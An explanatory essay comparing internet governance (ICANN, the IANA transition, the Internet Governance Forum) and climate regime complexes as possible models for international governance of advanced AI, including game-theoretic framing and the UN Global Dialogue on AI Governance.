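# Multi-stakeholder governance of cyberspace and climate change as models for governing AI

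## What multi-stakeholder governance is, and why AI is compared with the internet and the climate

Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making or coordination in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. Civil society means non-profit groups, campaigners and academics outside government and business. In multilateral governance, the older form, only states decide. Engineers, companies and non-profit bodies run much of the internet, and the role of governments varies by task. Efforts to limit climate change involve scientists, cities, banks and manufacturers as well as the states that sign the treaties. Since 2023, officials, researchers and AI companies have looked to both fields, among others, for ways to oversee advanced AI, also called frontier AI. This term covers the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which are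 programs that carry out tasks on their own.

Two meetings about the internet show the difference between the two forms. In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, convened a conference in Dubai. It was officially held to update telephone regulations, but the underlying dispute was over how far the agency should govern the internet. Only states voted, and the Western governments and their allies lost 89 to 55, as the political scientist Joseph Nye recounts in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (Nye, 2014). In 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference on internet governance where 800 representatives of governments, companies, civil society and the technical community produced a joint 12-page document. *Safeguarding cyberspace* (Nye, 2014) reports that the meeting still ended without consensus on who should govern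 cyberspace, and that many governments continued to argue for UN voting.

### The roles a participant can hold

Participants in multi-stakeholder governance may have little power over decisions. Campaign groups attend UN climate conferences as observers, who may speak but not vote. Advisers give opinions that others are free to ignore. Governments have roughly this advisory role at ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Nye describes them as having voices but not votes, and the voting directors come from outside government.

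People who draft rules or sign contracts can have more influence over what happens than a delegate with a vote. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers, writes many of the technical standards that networks follow, and it avoids formal votes in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Companies then choose which standards to build into their products, which gives them a second chance to influence the rules. Internet service providers connect their networks to one another through private contracts, without a treaty.

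The label "multi-stakeholder" is an unreliable guide to how an arrangement shares authority, so it is safer to look at the procedure. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, set a fairly strict test. At least two classes of actor (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms, civil society) must share in governing a public issue, and procedural rules must spread authority among them. The term is often used more loosely, for anything from a chance to comment to a vote. Raymond and DeNardis compared five cases, three of them from the internet, and found that internet governance often falls short of its own multi-stakeholder rhetoric. They also warn that actors can use the word to conceal or advance particular interests.

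### Regimes and regime complexes

A regime is the set of rules, norms and bodies that governs one international issue. Some issues have a single regime centred on one institution, but climate change has several. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) call this "loosely-coupled set of specific regimes" a regime complex, a term Victor and Kal Raustiala had earlier used for the rules on plant genetic resources.

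In a 2010 draft of the paper, Keohane and Victor place such arrangements on a scale that runs from a single institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to scattered institutions with no core and hardly any links between them. A regime complex lies between these extremes. Its parts are connected, but nobody designed the whole and no institution is in charge of it. For the climate, the draft lists the UN framework convention and its Kyoto Protocol, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the ozone treaty, World Bank funds, technology deals between pairs of countries, a forum of seventeen major economies, and California's limits on emissions.

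Keohane and Victor expect a single regime to form only where essentially all the most powerful actors want similar things across a broad issue. No such regime formed on climate because these actors' interests diverge and the issue contains many different problems. Governments also took it up at different times and resist changes to institutions in which they have already invested. Having separate institutions helped when UN talks on deforestation stalled, because the World Bank's work on a deforestation fund didn't depend on those talks and went ahead.

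None of this makes a regime complex a success. In a summary of their argument for Harvard's Belfer Center (2010), Keohane and Victor warn that dispersed institutions can multiply the points at which someone blocks progress. They propose six criteria for judging the result:

- coherence between the parts
- accountability
- effectiveness, including a reasonable level of compliance
- determinacy, meaning rules clear enough to plan investments by
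- sustainability, meaning that only a large shock would upset the arrangement
- epistemic quality, meaning rules that fit scientific knowledge and can change with it

The climate arrangements of 2010 ranked low on all six criteria. The published paper adds that there was "little reason for optimism" about cutting emissions fast enough to limit warming to two degrees. It makes the modest claim that the regime complex is better than any comprehensive regime that governments would actually accept.

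Nye applied the idea to cyberspace and compared its issues on four dimensions: depth (how well the rules fit together), breadth (how many actors accept them), fabric (the mix of state and non-state actors) and compliance. Domain names and technical standards score high on depth, breadth and compliance, although non-state actors do most of the work. Espionage scores low on all three. Cyberspace therefore has one working regime, for names and standards, within a much weaker regime complex. Nye argued that this regime works because almost everyone shares an interest in staying connected and no state had found that it would benefit from ceasing to comply, whereas interests diverge on espionage.

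### Agreements that enforce themselves, and agreements that do not

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each of these situations. In a coordination game, each party does best by doing what the others do. Suppose two countries must each pick a directory that translates internet names into addresses. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. The numbers are illustrative.

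| Coordination game | B uses directory 1 | B uses directory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses directory 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses directory 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both countries use directory 1, a country that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 3 to 0, because its users can no longer reach the other's. Neither country therefore needs an inspector or court to hold it to the choice. The same is true at the 2, 2 outcome, so an inferior standard can survive for decades because any country that abandons it alone ends up worse off. The parties may still quarrel bitterly over which directory to share and who runs it, but they have little reason to cheat once they agree.

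A prisoner's dilemma works the other way. Here each party gains by cheating whatever the others do, though all lose if all cheat. Suppose that the two countries have promised to cut their emissions:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cuts emissions | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts emissions** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cuts, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by keeping its word. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping its word. A does better by cheating either way, and so does B, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

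One of three ways out is a penalty. Cheating always brings 1 extra point in this table, so a penalty removes the temptation if its expected value (its size multiplied by the chance of detection) is above 1. A penalty of 4 works if inspectors catch half of all cheats, because the expected penalty is 2, but fails if they catch one in five, because it is then only 0.8. Harsh penalties are therefore of little use without verification, which means checking whether a party has done what it promised without relying on its own word.

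Another way to keep countries cutting is to repeat the interaction. Suppose that each country stops cutting for good once it sees the other cheat. A country that cheats then gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in every round after it. Each country therefore does better by continuing to cut, as long as it values a payoff in the next round at least a third as much as the same payoff now. This needs no court, but each country must be able to see what the other is doing. The remaining way is to change the payoffs, for example by forming a club whose benefits go only to members that keep the rules.

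Advanced AI poses both kinds of problem. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) see a need for shared standards to prevent competition between parallel technical systems, which is a coordination problem. They also describe a possible race to the bottom, in which states with looser rules gain an advantage. This problem has the structure shown in the second table. A precedent's success with the first kind of problem is weak evidence that it would work for the second.

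Which table applies also depends on what the parties believe. If a government thinks a reckless AI project would endanger its own population as much as anyone else's, its payoff of 4 for cheating shrinks. If that payoff falls below 3, the government does best to show restraint when the other side does, and the main obstacle becomes doubt about what the other side will do.

### Whom AI oversight would have to coordinate

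AI has few central actors. Tallberg and colleagues describe its development as the work of a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe, which depend on hardware makers such as Nvidia. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are also central. The United States and China matter most among governments because they have jurisdiction over most of the leading developers. Other states have less control over the technology but will still be affected by it, and civil society supplies much of the outside criticism and some of the expertise.

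Overseeing these actors would require, at a minimum, assessing the risks, setting limits, checking that developers respect them, and responding when something goes wrong. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), António Guterres gave three reasons why this will be hard: powerful models are already widely available to the public; AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace; and the private sector leads the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

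### The search for models in 2023

The nuclear comparison came first. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 May 2023, the company's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The three suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable, and that companies could begin voluntarily. Models below the threshold, which in OpenAI's view included the systems of the time, would be exempt from licences and audits.

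Guterres said in June that he favoured the idea, but that "only member states can create it", the Port Stephens Examiner reported in *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog*. In July he told the Security Council that a new UN body might take inspiration from the nuclear agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the IPCC.

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI panel modelled on the climate panel, the IPCC. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) argued that politicians first had to understand what they were regulating. Like the IPCC, the AI panel would assess existing research rather than do its own. Computer scientists would lead it, and it would not propose policy. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety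 (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles for the panel, including stable and independent funding, respect for companies' intellectual property, and no regulatory authority. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

A panel covers only the first of the four tasks, assessing risk, and leaves the rest to others. An agency with inspectors would set limits and check that they were followed, which is far more ambitious and much harder to get states to accept. The backers' interests also matter, because a panel without regulatory power would place little burden on the companies whose leaders proposed it.

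The nuclear model also fits AI awkwardly. States dominate the IAEA, and the nuclear industry had only limited involvement in it until recently, according to an expert consulted for a 2024 collection of lessons from other institutions. Microsoft, which consulted the expert, develops AI and so has a stake in the subject. In AI, by contrast, companies hold most of the knowledge. Internet governance offers decades of experience with private actors in the lead, and climate governance offers experience with a worldwide risk that governments had to act on before the science was complete.

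The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024, and predicted that overlapping bodies would develop, as they had for the climate. Alongside risk and security, it included sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries among the tasks of governance, which the companies' proposals had treated lightly. It presented cyberspace partly as a warning, because discord among the major powers had left governance there extremely fragmented.

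### Four questions for any precedent

Comparisons between fields are scarce. *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019), a review of two decades of research, identifies a lack of studies that cover several cases and issues. Four questions make it possible to compare arrangements as different as an internet registry, an ozone treaty and a company's safety pledge.

Who decides? This covers formal authority and also practical control, such as the power of companies to adopt a standard or leave it unused.

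AI models are harder to check than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because a copied model weighs nothing. The data centres that train the largest models are easier to check because they are big and use a lot of electricity.

A party that stays out of an agreement or cheats on it hurts itself in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gains unless somebody penalizes it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, so any penalty has to come from customers, the press or a damaged reputation.

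AI products can spread much faster than states agree on rules. Guterres told the Security Council that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. After the first atomic bombs, states took eighteen years to agree on the partial test ban of 1963, which Nye counts as the first arms control treaty of the nuclear age. They took another five to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

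## ICANN and the internet's names and addresses

The internet works only if certain names and numbers mean the same thing everywhere. Domain names are the most familiar of these. Computers find one another by numeric address, so the domain name system translates a name such as www.ntia.doc.gov into a number such as 170.110.225.163. Lawrence Strickling, then the US Commerce Department official responsible for domain name policy, compared the system to an address book in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016). The translation starts at the root, a file that lists every top-level domain, such as .com, .org or .uk, and the servers that hold the names under it. If half the world used a root file that pointed .org to different servers, the same web address could lead to two different sites.

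Address blocks must also be unique, because traffic meant for one network could otherwise arrive at another. Protocol numbers, the codes software uses to label what it sends, must be unique as well, because programs from different companies have to read each code the same way.

ICANN, a California non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates all three. It keeps the list of top-level domains, allocates large blocks of addresses to five regional registries, and maintains the tables of protocol numbers for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body made up of engineers. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN has no regulatory authority from any government and may not regulate online services or content outside this narrow mission. Its power comes from its contracts with the operators of generic domains such as .org, called registries,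 and with the registrars that sell names to the public.

Anyone may set up a rival root, and several people have. Few people use them, because a site on a rival root is visible only to people who change their computer's settings. This is a coordination game, so ICANN doesn't need to punish anyone who leaves the shared root. Anyone can also easily check whether a name leads where it should.

### Who decides

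Three supporting organisations develop policy at ICANN, one each for addresses, country domains such as .uk, and generic domains such as .com. The council for generic domains votes in two houses. Registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in one house. The other has thirteen votes, divided mainly between commercial and non-commercial users. A policy needs a majority in each house, so four members of the smaller house can block a proposal that all thirteen members of the larger one support. The larger house can start a policy process without the smaller house if more than two-thirds of its members agree.

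Policies then go to a board of sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight of them, each supporting organisation picks two, and a body for ordinary internet users picks one. ICANN's president has the last seat. No government official may be a director.

Governments sit on an advisory committee open to every state. The board can reject their ordinary advice by a simple majority. If the committee adopts advice without a formal objection, however, the board needs 60 per cent to reject it and must then look for a solution both sides can accept. With all sixteen directors voting, that means ten votes instead of nine. A single government can deprive advice of this status by objecting. BTW Media's *GAC Advice and the Governmental Veto That Is Not Called One* argues that the legal threshold may understate governments' influence, because the duty to negotiate puts pressure on directors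 before any vote. It also cites a 2011 decision on .xxx, a domain for pornography, as proof that the board can reject governments' advice.

The Empowered Community, a legal association of the three supporting organisations, the governments' committee and the users' committee, is the final check on the board. It can reject budgets and strategic plans, block changes to ordinary bylaws, remove individual directors or the whole board except the president, and enforce these rights in court. Changes to the most important bylaws need its approval. When the board has acted on the governments' consensus advice, their committee cannot vote on any challenge to that action.

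The Empowered Community has seldom used its stronger powers. It can reject the budget for the technical functions during a window each year, but nobody filed a petition to do so in 2025 or 2026, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2025) and *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026). *Community revolts over ICANN's auction proceeds power grab*, an article in the trade publication Domain Incite, described the body's budget role as rubber-stamping. The lack of petitions could also mean that the board avoids proposals likely to provoke one, and the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

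### How Washington gave up its role

The Empowered Community dates from 2016, when the US government ended its formal role in the system. Until then, ICANN processed each request to change the root file, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) confirmed that ICANN had followed the procedure, and the company Verisign edited the file.

Washington had always described this role as temporary. President Clinton ordered the privatisation of the domain name system in 1997, and private groups formed ICANN the next year to take over its management. From 2000, ICANN carried out the technical functions under an NTIA contract that cost the government nothing. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role if ICANN could convene the internet's users and operators to write an acceptable plan. The plan needed broad community support and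 had to meet four conditions:

- support and strengthen the multi-stakeholder model
- keep the domain name system secure, stable and resilient
- meet the needs of the customers who rely on the technical functions
- keep the internet open

NTIA added that it would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental replacement. Governments that wanted a UN agency in charge could join the discussions, but the US government had ruled out that outcome before the talks began.

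Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* reports that the communities responsible for names, addresses and protocols each drafted a proposal, and a coordinating group merged the three in October 2015. A separate working group, CCWG-Accountability, wrote the new checks on ICANN's board. Some participants feared that governments would gain influence if they joined the Empowered Community and could also issue consensus advice by majority vote. The group therefore recommended changing the rules on governments' advice, and the final bylaws count advice as consensus only if no government objects.

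The work took longer than planned, and NTIA extended its contract by a year, to 30 September 2016. ICANN submitted the finished plan in March 2016 and NTIA approved it in June. By Strickling's count, participants had spent more than 26,000 working hours on it and held over 600 meetings and calls. ICANN and Verisign also tested the new procedure for 90 days alongside the old one.

Opposition in the United States peaked in the last weeks before the transfer. Critics warned that the government was giving away the internet and that Russia and China would be able to censor it. Strickling told a Senate subcommittee that nobody had described a plausible way for this to happen, since governments would remain advisers and their officials still could not join the board. Plaintiffs then asked a federal court in Galveston, Texas, to stop the transfer, but the court refused. Strickling (2016) announced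 in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* that the contract had expired on 1 October 2016. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) dates the last step to 20 October, when the agency released Verisign from having to seek its approval for changes to the root file.

The US government gave up fairly little. Strickling called its part in updating the root file "largely clerical", and it had never been able to reject an ICANN budget or remove a director. Keeping the role also gave other governments a reason to cite when they demanded UN control. Almost 30 of the 89 countries that had backed a larger role for the UN's telecommunications agency in Dubai in 2012 joined the governments' consensus to move the plan forward. Strickling was defending his own policy, but his reasoning is consistent with American incentives. The root is valuable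 to American companies because everyone uses it, so a small concession that kept other countries from building their own roots was worthwhile for the United States.

### The refused sale of .org

The new arrangements faced a hard test in November 2019, when the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a recently formed private equity firm. *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (Murphy, 2020) gives the price as $1.13 billion. More than 10.5 million names ended in .org, many of them belonging to charities and campaign groups. The deal would turn the registry, a non-profit called Public Interest Registry, into a for-profit company with $360 million of debt.

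ICANN at first played down its role, saying in December 2019 that it "does not have the authority" to act on the matter, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*. But under clause 7.5 of its contract with the registry, a change of control needed ICANN's written approval, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), ICANN then requested more information three times, and the two sides extended the deadline five times. Protesters delivered a petition in Los Angeles, and ICANN received more than 30 letters. The registry offered to cap its prices until June 2027 and to create a council that could veto changes to its policies on censorship and user data.

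In January 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, demanded information from ICANN. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale and said he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect the non-profit community. ICANN's board voted to refuse on 30 April. It objected that the debt would benefit the investors but not .org, that the registry would not say exactly how much each investor owned, and that the registry's own board would have to approve the proposed council's members. The directors also did not want ICANN to have to enforce the new promises.

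ICANN's directors held the formal power over the sale, under one clause in a private contract. Neither the Empowered Community nor national governments had a vote. When the address organisation, one of the Community's five members, asked for records on how ICANN would decide, ICANN's lawyer replied that the request was too broad and exceeded the organisation's authority, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*.

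It is harder to tell how much the attorney general mattered. The board wrote that his letter supported its decision but did not determine it, and gave many reasons of its own. Still, ICANN had first said that it lacked authority, then refused the sale fifteen days after the attorney general, who had legal power over it, told it to. The government with real leverage in this case was California's, whereas critics of the 2016 transfer had worried about Russia and China. Ethos Capital said the decision set a "dangerous precedent" for the industry.

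### What participants think of ICANN

Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, measured how much people trust ICANN. In 2018 and 2019 they interviewed 467 insiders: all 30 people who had served on the board since 2015, 132 staff and 305 community participants. They also interviewed 62 "informed outsiders", who work on internet governance but not at ICANN. The table shows average confidence in each institution, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

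| Institution | ICANN insiders | Informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional address registries | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Own national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| International Telecommunication Union | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Insiders trusted institutions less the more states were involved in them, as one would expect of people who choose to spend their time in bodies where states play a small part. The outsiders gave the Internet Governance Forum a high score for a similar reason, since Jongen and Scholte recruited them from its regular participants. Confidence in ICANN also fell with distance from its centre, from 3.11 among staff and 3.00 on the board to 2.45 in the wider community.

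In a separate survey, 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations rated fourteen global institutions on a scale from 0 to 3. ICANN came fifth with 1.7, just ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, but 49.7 per cent of the leaders gave no opinion of it. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public, because so few people have heard of ICANN.

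In a later article based on the same 467 interviews, Jongen and Scholte asked who has influence. Almost half of the insiders (48.4 per cent) saw the largest possible gap in influence between fluent English speakers and people with little English, and 40.3 per cent saw an equally large gap between rich and poor regions. Only the gap between regions was associated with lower confidence in ICANN. People seem to forgive a good deal of inequality in a body whose main job is to keep the internet running. However, the sample leaves out anyone who gave up after a meeting or two, and they may have been less forgiving.

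### The charge of capture

A more serious accusation is that the domain name industry controls the body meant to oversee it. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, published in early 2026, Chris McElroy asks why the end of US oversight felt to many like a move to "corporate capture". McElroy belonged to a group that set up top-level domains on rival roots. He complains that ICANN ignored their claims and later invited applications for new domains at about $180,000 each, which most of them couldn't afford. He admits that this history has biased him.

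Charles Mok replied to McElroy in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. Mok formerly chaired ICANN's users' organisation for Asia and the Pacific and now serves on ICANN's nominating committee. He rejected McElroy's description of ICANN's accountability as "performative" and pointed out that civil society had been part of ICANN from the start, though he conceded that on his most cynical days he would not completely object to calling its role there decorative.

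The voting rules support part of McElroy's charge. Registries and registrars can block any policy on generic domains, including policies that would bind them, and few regulated industries have such a veto over the rules that govern them. They have much less control over the board, where their house directly chooses one of the sixteen directors. The .org decision also went against a registry and the buyer that had offered about a billion dollars for it. On this evidence, the industry is better at stopping new obligations than at getting its own projects approved.

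### Whether AI has anything like a root

ICANN can make rules because registries need a place in the domain name system's shared root, whereas people don't all have to use the same AI model. Mark Datysgeld, who commented on McElroy's article, notes that developers who dislike a policy can copy an open model, retrain it and run it elsewhere. He suggests looking for control points in the supply of computing power and in the platforms that distribute AI products.

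Chips are the hardest part of AI to do without. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. The governments with jurisdiction over these companies therefore have strong control over the supply. They also have more reason to use it than a government that controls the root, because a country makes its own internet less useful by shutting others out of the root but may gain a lead by denying a rival advanced chips. The United States began restricting sales of such chips to China in October 2022, which is roughly the opposite of what it did with the root. It would have reason to share control only if it came to fear an unrestrained race more than it valued its lead.

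Chip controls can slow the training of the largest new models, but even tight controls wouldn't stop people from using open models they have already downloaded. According to Datysgeld, existing open models can do a wide range of tasks, legal and illegal, on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory.

Another possible control point is the API, the connection through which many customers' software sends requests to the strongest models on developers' computers. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would turn these connections into an artificial bottleneck. A new body of states, companies, researchers and civil society would license the APIs of high-risk models and could revoke access keys or strike violators from its register. Licensed APIs would also sit under a new top-level domain, .aiapi, created with ICANN's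 help.

The licence could work if large customers or governments insisted on it. The .aiapi domain would add little force, because an expelled developer could offer the same model at another web address within hours. The developer would lose only the sign of approval that the name carries, whereas a site removed from the shared root becomes unreachable for nearly everyone. Bayer acknowledges that developers could bypass the scheme through unregistered APIs or private systems, but hopes that reputation will keep most of them in it. ICANN would also be reluctant to help enforce the scheme, given its ban on regulating content and its refusal to police the promises made for .org.

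Technical standards for agents are the closest match to the internet's own institutions. An agent is more useful if it can connect to many tools and to other companies' agents, which requires a common language. Anthropic published one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024 and passed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in late 2025. Like the holder of the root, Anthropic gained by sharing control, because competitors are more likely to adopt a standard that no single rival owns.

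Such standards govern how agents connect, however, so an agent can follow a protocol perfectly while carrying out a harmful instruction. Other standards deal with conduct. In 2023 ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published one on how organisations should manage AI. A device has to follow the internet's protocols to connect, but a model works just as well if its developer ignores the management standard, so the pressure to comply has to come from a law or a large customer.

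A registry of AI agents might combine the two. If banks, shops and websites refused to deal with unregistered agents, developers would need the registry much as websites need the DNS root, and the registry could set conditions for registration. It would cover only agents whose developers want them to do business openly.

### Arguments for and against the internet model

Supporters of the comparison mostly want AI governance to adopt the participatory practices of internet governance. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, draws three lessons: no single group can answer all the questions a technology raises, poorer countries need a place from the start, and civil society must have a voice to balance companies and states. ICANN's history partly supports him. People who disagreed about a great deal agreed on the transfer plan, and contracts have bound registries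 in many countries without a treaty. Yet open participation did not prevent the large gaps in influence that ICANN's own insiders report.

Mok thinks ICANN cannot be a model for AI, although he would like AI governance to share its bottom-up decision-making. He argues that ICANN grew out of unusually good conditions. The US government wanted to hand over the system, respected engineers had already built working institutions, and fees on domain names gave ICANN a steady income. People also wanted a single global internet, but few governments today want a single global AI. Many are trying to build their own, and the leading companies have no comparable reason to give up control.

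ICANN's narrow task also limits its use as a model for governing AI. It can avoid most political quarrels because it manages identifiers, not content. An overseer of advanced AI would have to judge what models can do and whether their developers have made them safe enough, and questions of that kind are outside ICANN's remit under its bylaws. Speed is another problem. Handing over a clerical function took more than two years from announcement to completion, even though nearly all the parties wanted to keep a single root.

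## The Internet Governance Forum and the UN dialogue on AI

Governments that disliked American influence over ICANN tried to end it at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The UN had called the summit to spread communications technology to poorer countries, but control of internet names and addresses became its most bitter dispute. China, Brazil and other developing countries wanted governments to oversee the system together, while the United States and most of the internet industry wanted to leave ICANN in charge.

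According to the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), the leaders in Geneva only acknowledged "differing views" on the existing institutions. The UN Secretary-General then set up the working group, with members from governments, business and civil society, to prepare for Tunis. According to an account published by Tudor Rose, the group succeeded partly because it did not negotiate. Members tried to understand one another and then presented a range of options, including a council of governments that would take over the US Commerce Department's role.

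### The bargain in Tunis

The final agreement, the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), gave both sides wording they could use. In it, governments affirmed that authority over public policy for the internet is "the sovereign right of States" and that all governments should have an equal role. They also agreed that the existing arrangements had worked well, so ICANN kept its role under its contract with the US government. The demand for more state control went into a separate process, "enhanced cooperation", which would let governments carry out their policy responsibilities on an equal footing but keep them out of day-to-day technical operations. Nobody defined what this meant in practice, and a working group that later tried to do so ended in 2018 without agreed recommendations.

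The Tunis text also defines internet governance, in terms the UN still uses, as the development and application of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape the internet's evolution and use. Governments, the private sector and civil society do this "in their respective roles". The definition is broad enough to cover a treaty, a technical standard or a contract between two networks. But it doesn't specify the roles, so a government can take the phrase to mean that states decide and everyone else advises, and an engineer can take it to mean nearly the opposite.

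The main practical result was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting open to all these groups and first held in Athens in 2006. Its mandate is to discuss policy, exchange information, identify emerging issues and advise on access in developing countries. It may make recommendations "where appropriate", but it has "no oversight function" and cannot bind anyone. The IGF gave ICANN's critics a regular place to raise their complaints without reducing the United States' control.

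### How the forum works

A 40-member advisory group plans the forum's programme, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Session Proposals for 2026 IGF*. Its members come from governments, companies, civil society, the technical community and academia. Anyone can suggest themes or propose a session, and the group chooses among the proposed workshops. The group agreed the overall theme for 2026 with the host country, Kenya, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Words to action*.

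The forum's 21st meeting opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026. CADE's *Internet Governance Forum 2026 (IGF 2026)* puts expected attendance at more than 9,000 people from over 165 countries, with more than 250 sessions. Host countries pay much of the cost of each meeting. The secretariat has traditionally depended on voluntary donations from a fairly small group of governments, companies and technical bodies, including ICANN.

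The forum's clearest influence has been the spread of similar meetings. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) counts more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, covering a majority of member states. It is much harder to show that a discussion at the IGF changed a law, a standard or a company's conduct. The forum takes no decisions, so another body has to act for it to have any effect, and that body will usually have had its own reasons to act.

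### What the 20-year review changed

The outcome document, Resolution 80/173, concluded a review of the summit's results 20 years on. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 17 December 2025. Until then, the Assembly had to renew the IGF's mandate every few years. The resolution made the forum permanent and promised it stable staffing and resources under the UN's budget procedures. It also invited the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable way to fund the forum.

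The forum must now report its outcomes to other UN bodies, and the Assembly asked those bodies to take them into account. The Assembly also told the forum to work on a dialogue among governments, with all other stakeholders taking part. It gave the forum no decision-making power and left the 2005 definition unchanged. *IGF Paper beyond permanence* warns that giving the forum a permanent mandate without also strengthening it could entrench its limitations.

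The old disagreement continued after the review. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, welcomed the resolution as deepening the multi-stakeholder approach. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, described the resolution as support for consolidating a "multilateral approach", though translation may explain part of the difference. Afnic's reading is closer to the text, in which governments recognised that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". But the text also reaffirms enhanced cooperation, so governments that want more state control can still cite it.

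### A similar forum for AI

The UN has created a comparable forum for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments committed to it in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the General Assembly established the forum by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, civil society, academics and engineers to exchange practices and look for common approaches. A separate UN panel handles scientific assessment and presents its findings at each session. Like the IGF, the Dialogue cannot make binding decisions.

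States have more control over the Dialogue than over the IGF. The President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors to chair it. The first co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent the first half of 2026 consulting on its themes. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that governments ranked capacity-building (helping countries use and develop AI) first, while nearly every other group put safety first.

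The UN dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200. Participants discussed AI's opportunities, gaps in access and capacity, safety, and human rights.

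Companies and civil society could speak, but governments had more time in the opening plenary. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside two hours for governments and one hour for a multi-stakeholder segment. People from outside government could also apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, co-chaired one.

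Technology executives had a more prominent role in a separate body, the AI for Good Global Commission. The International Telecommunication Union's chief launched it on 2 July with Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include several heads of state and government, as well as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andy Jassy of Amazon. The commission first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, and made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority. Getting them online is worthwhile, but it requires little of AI companies on safety and could bring those companies new customers.

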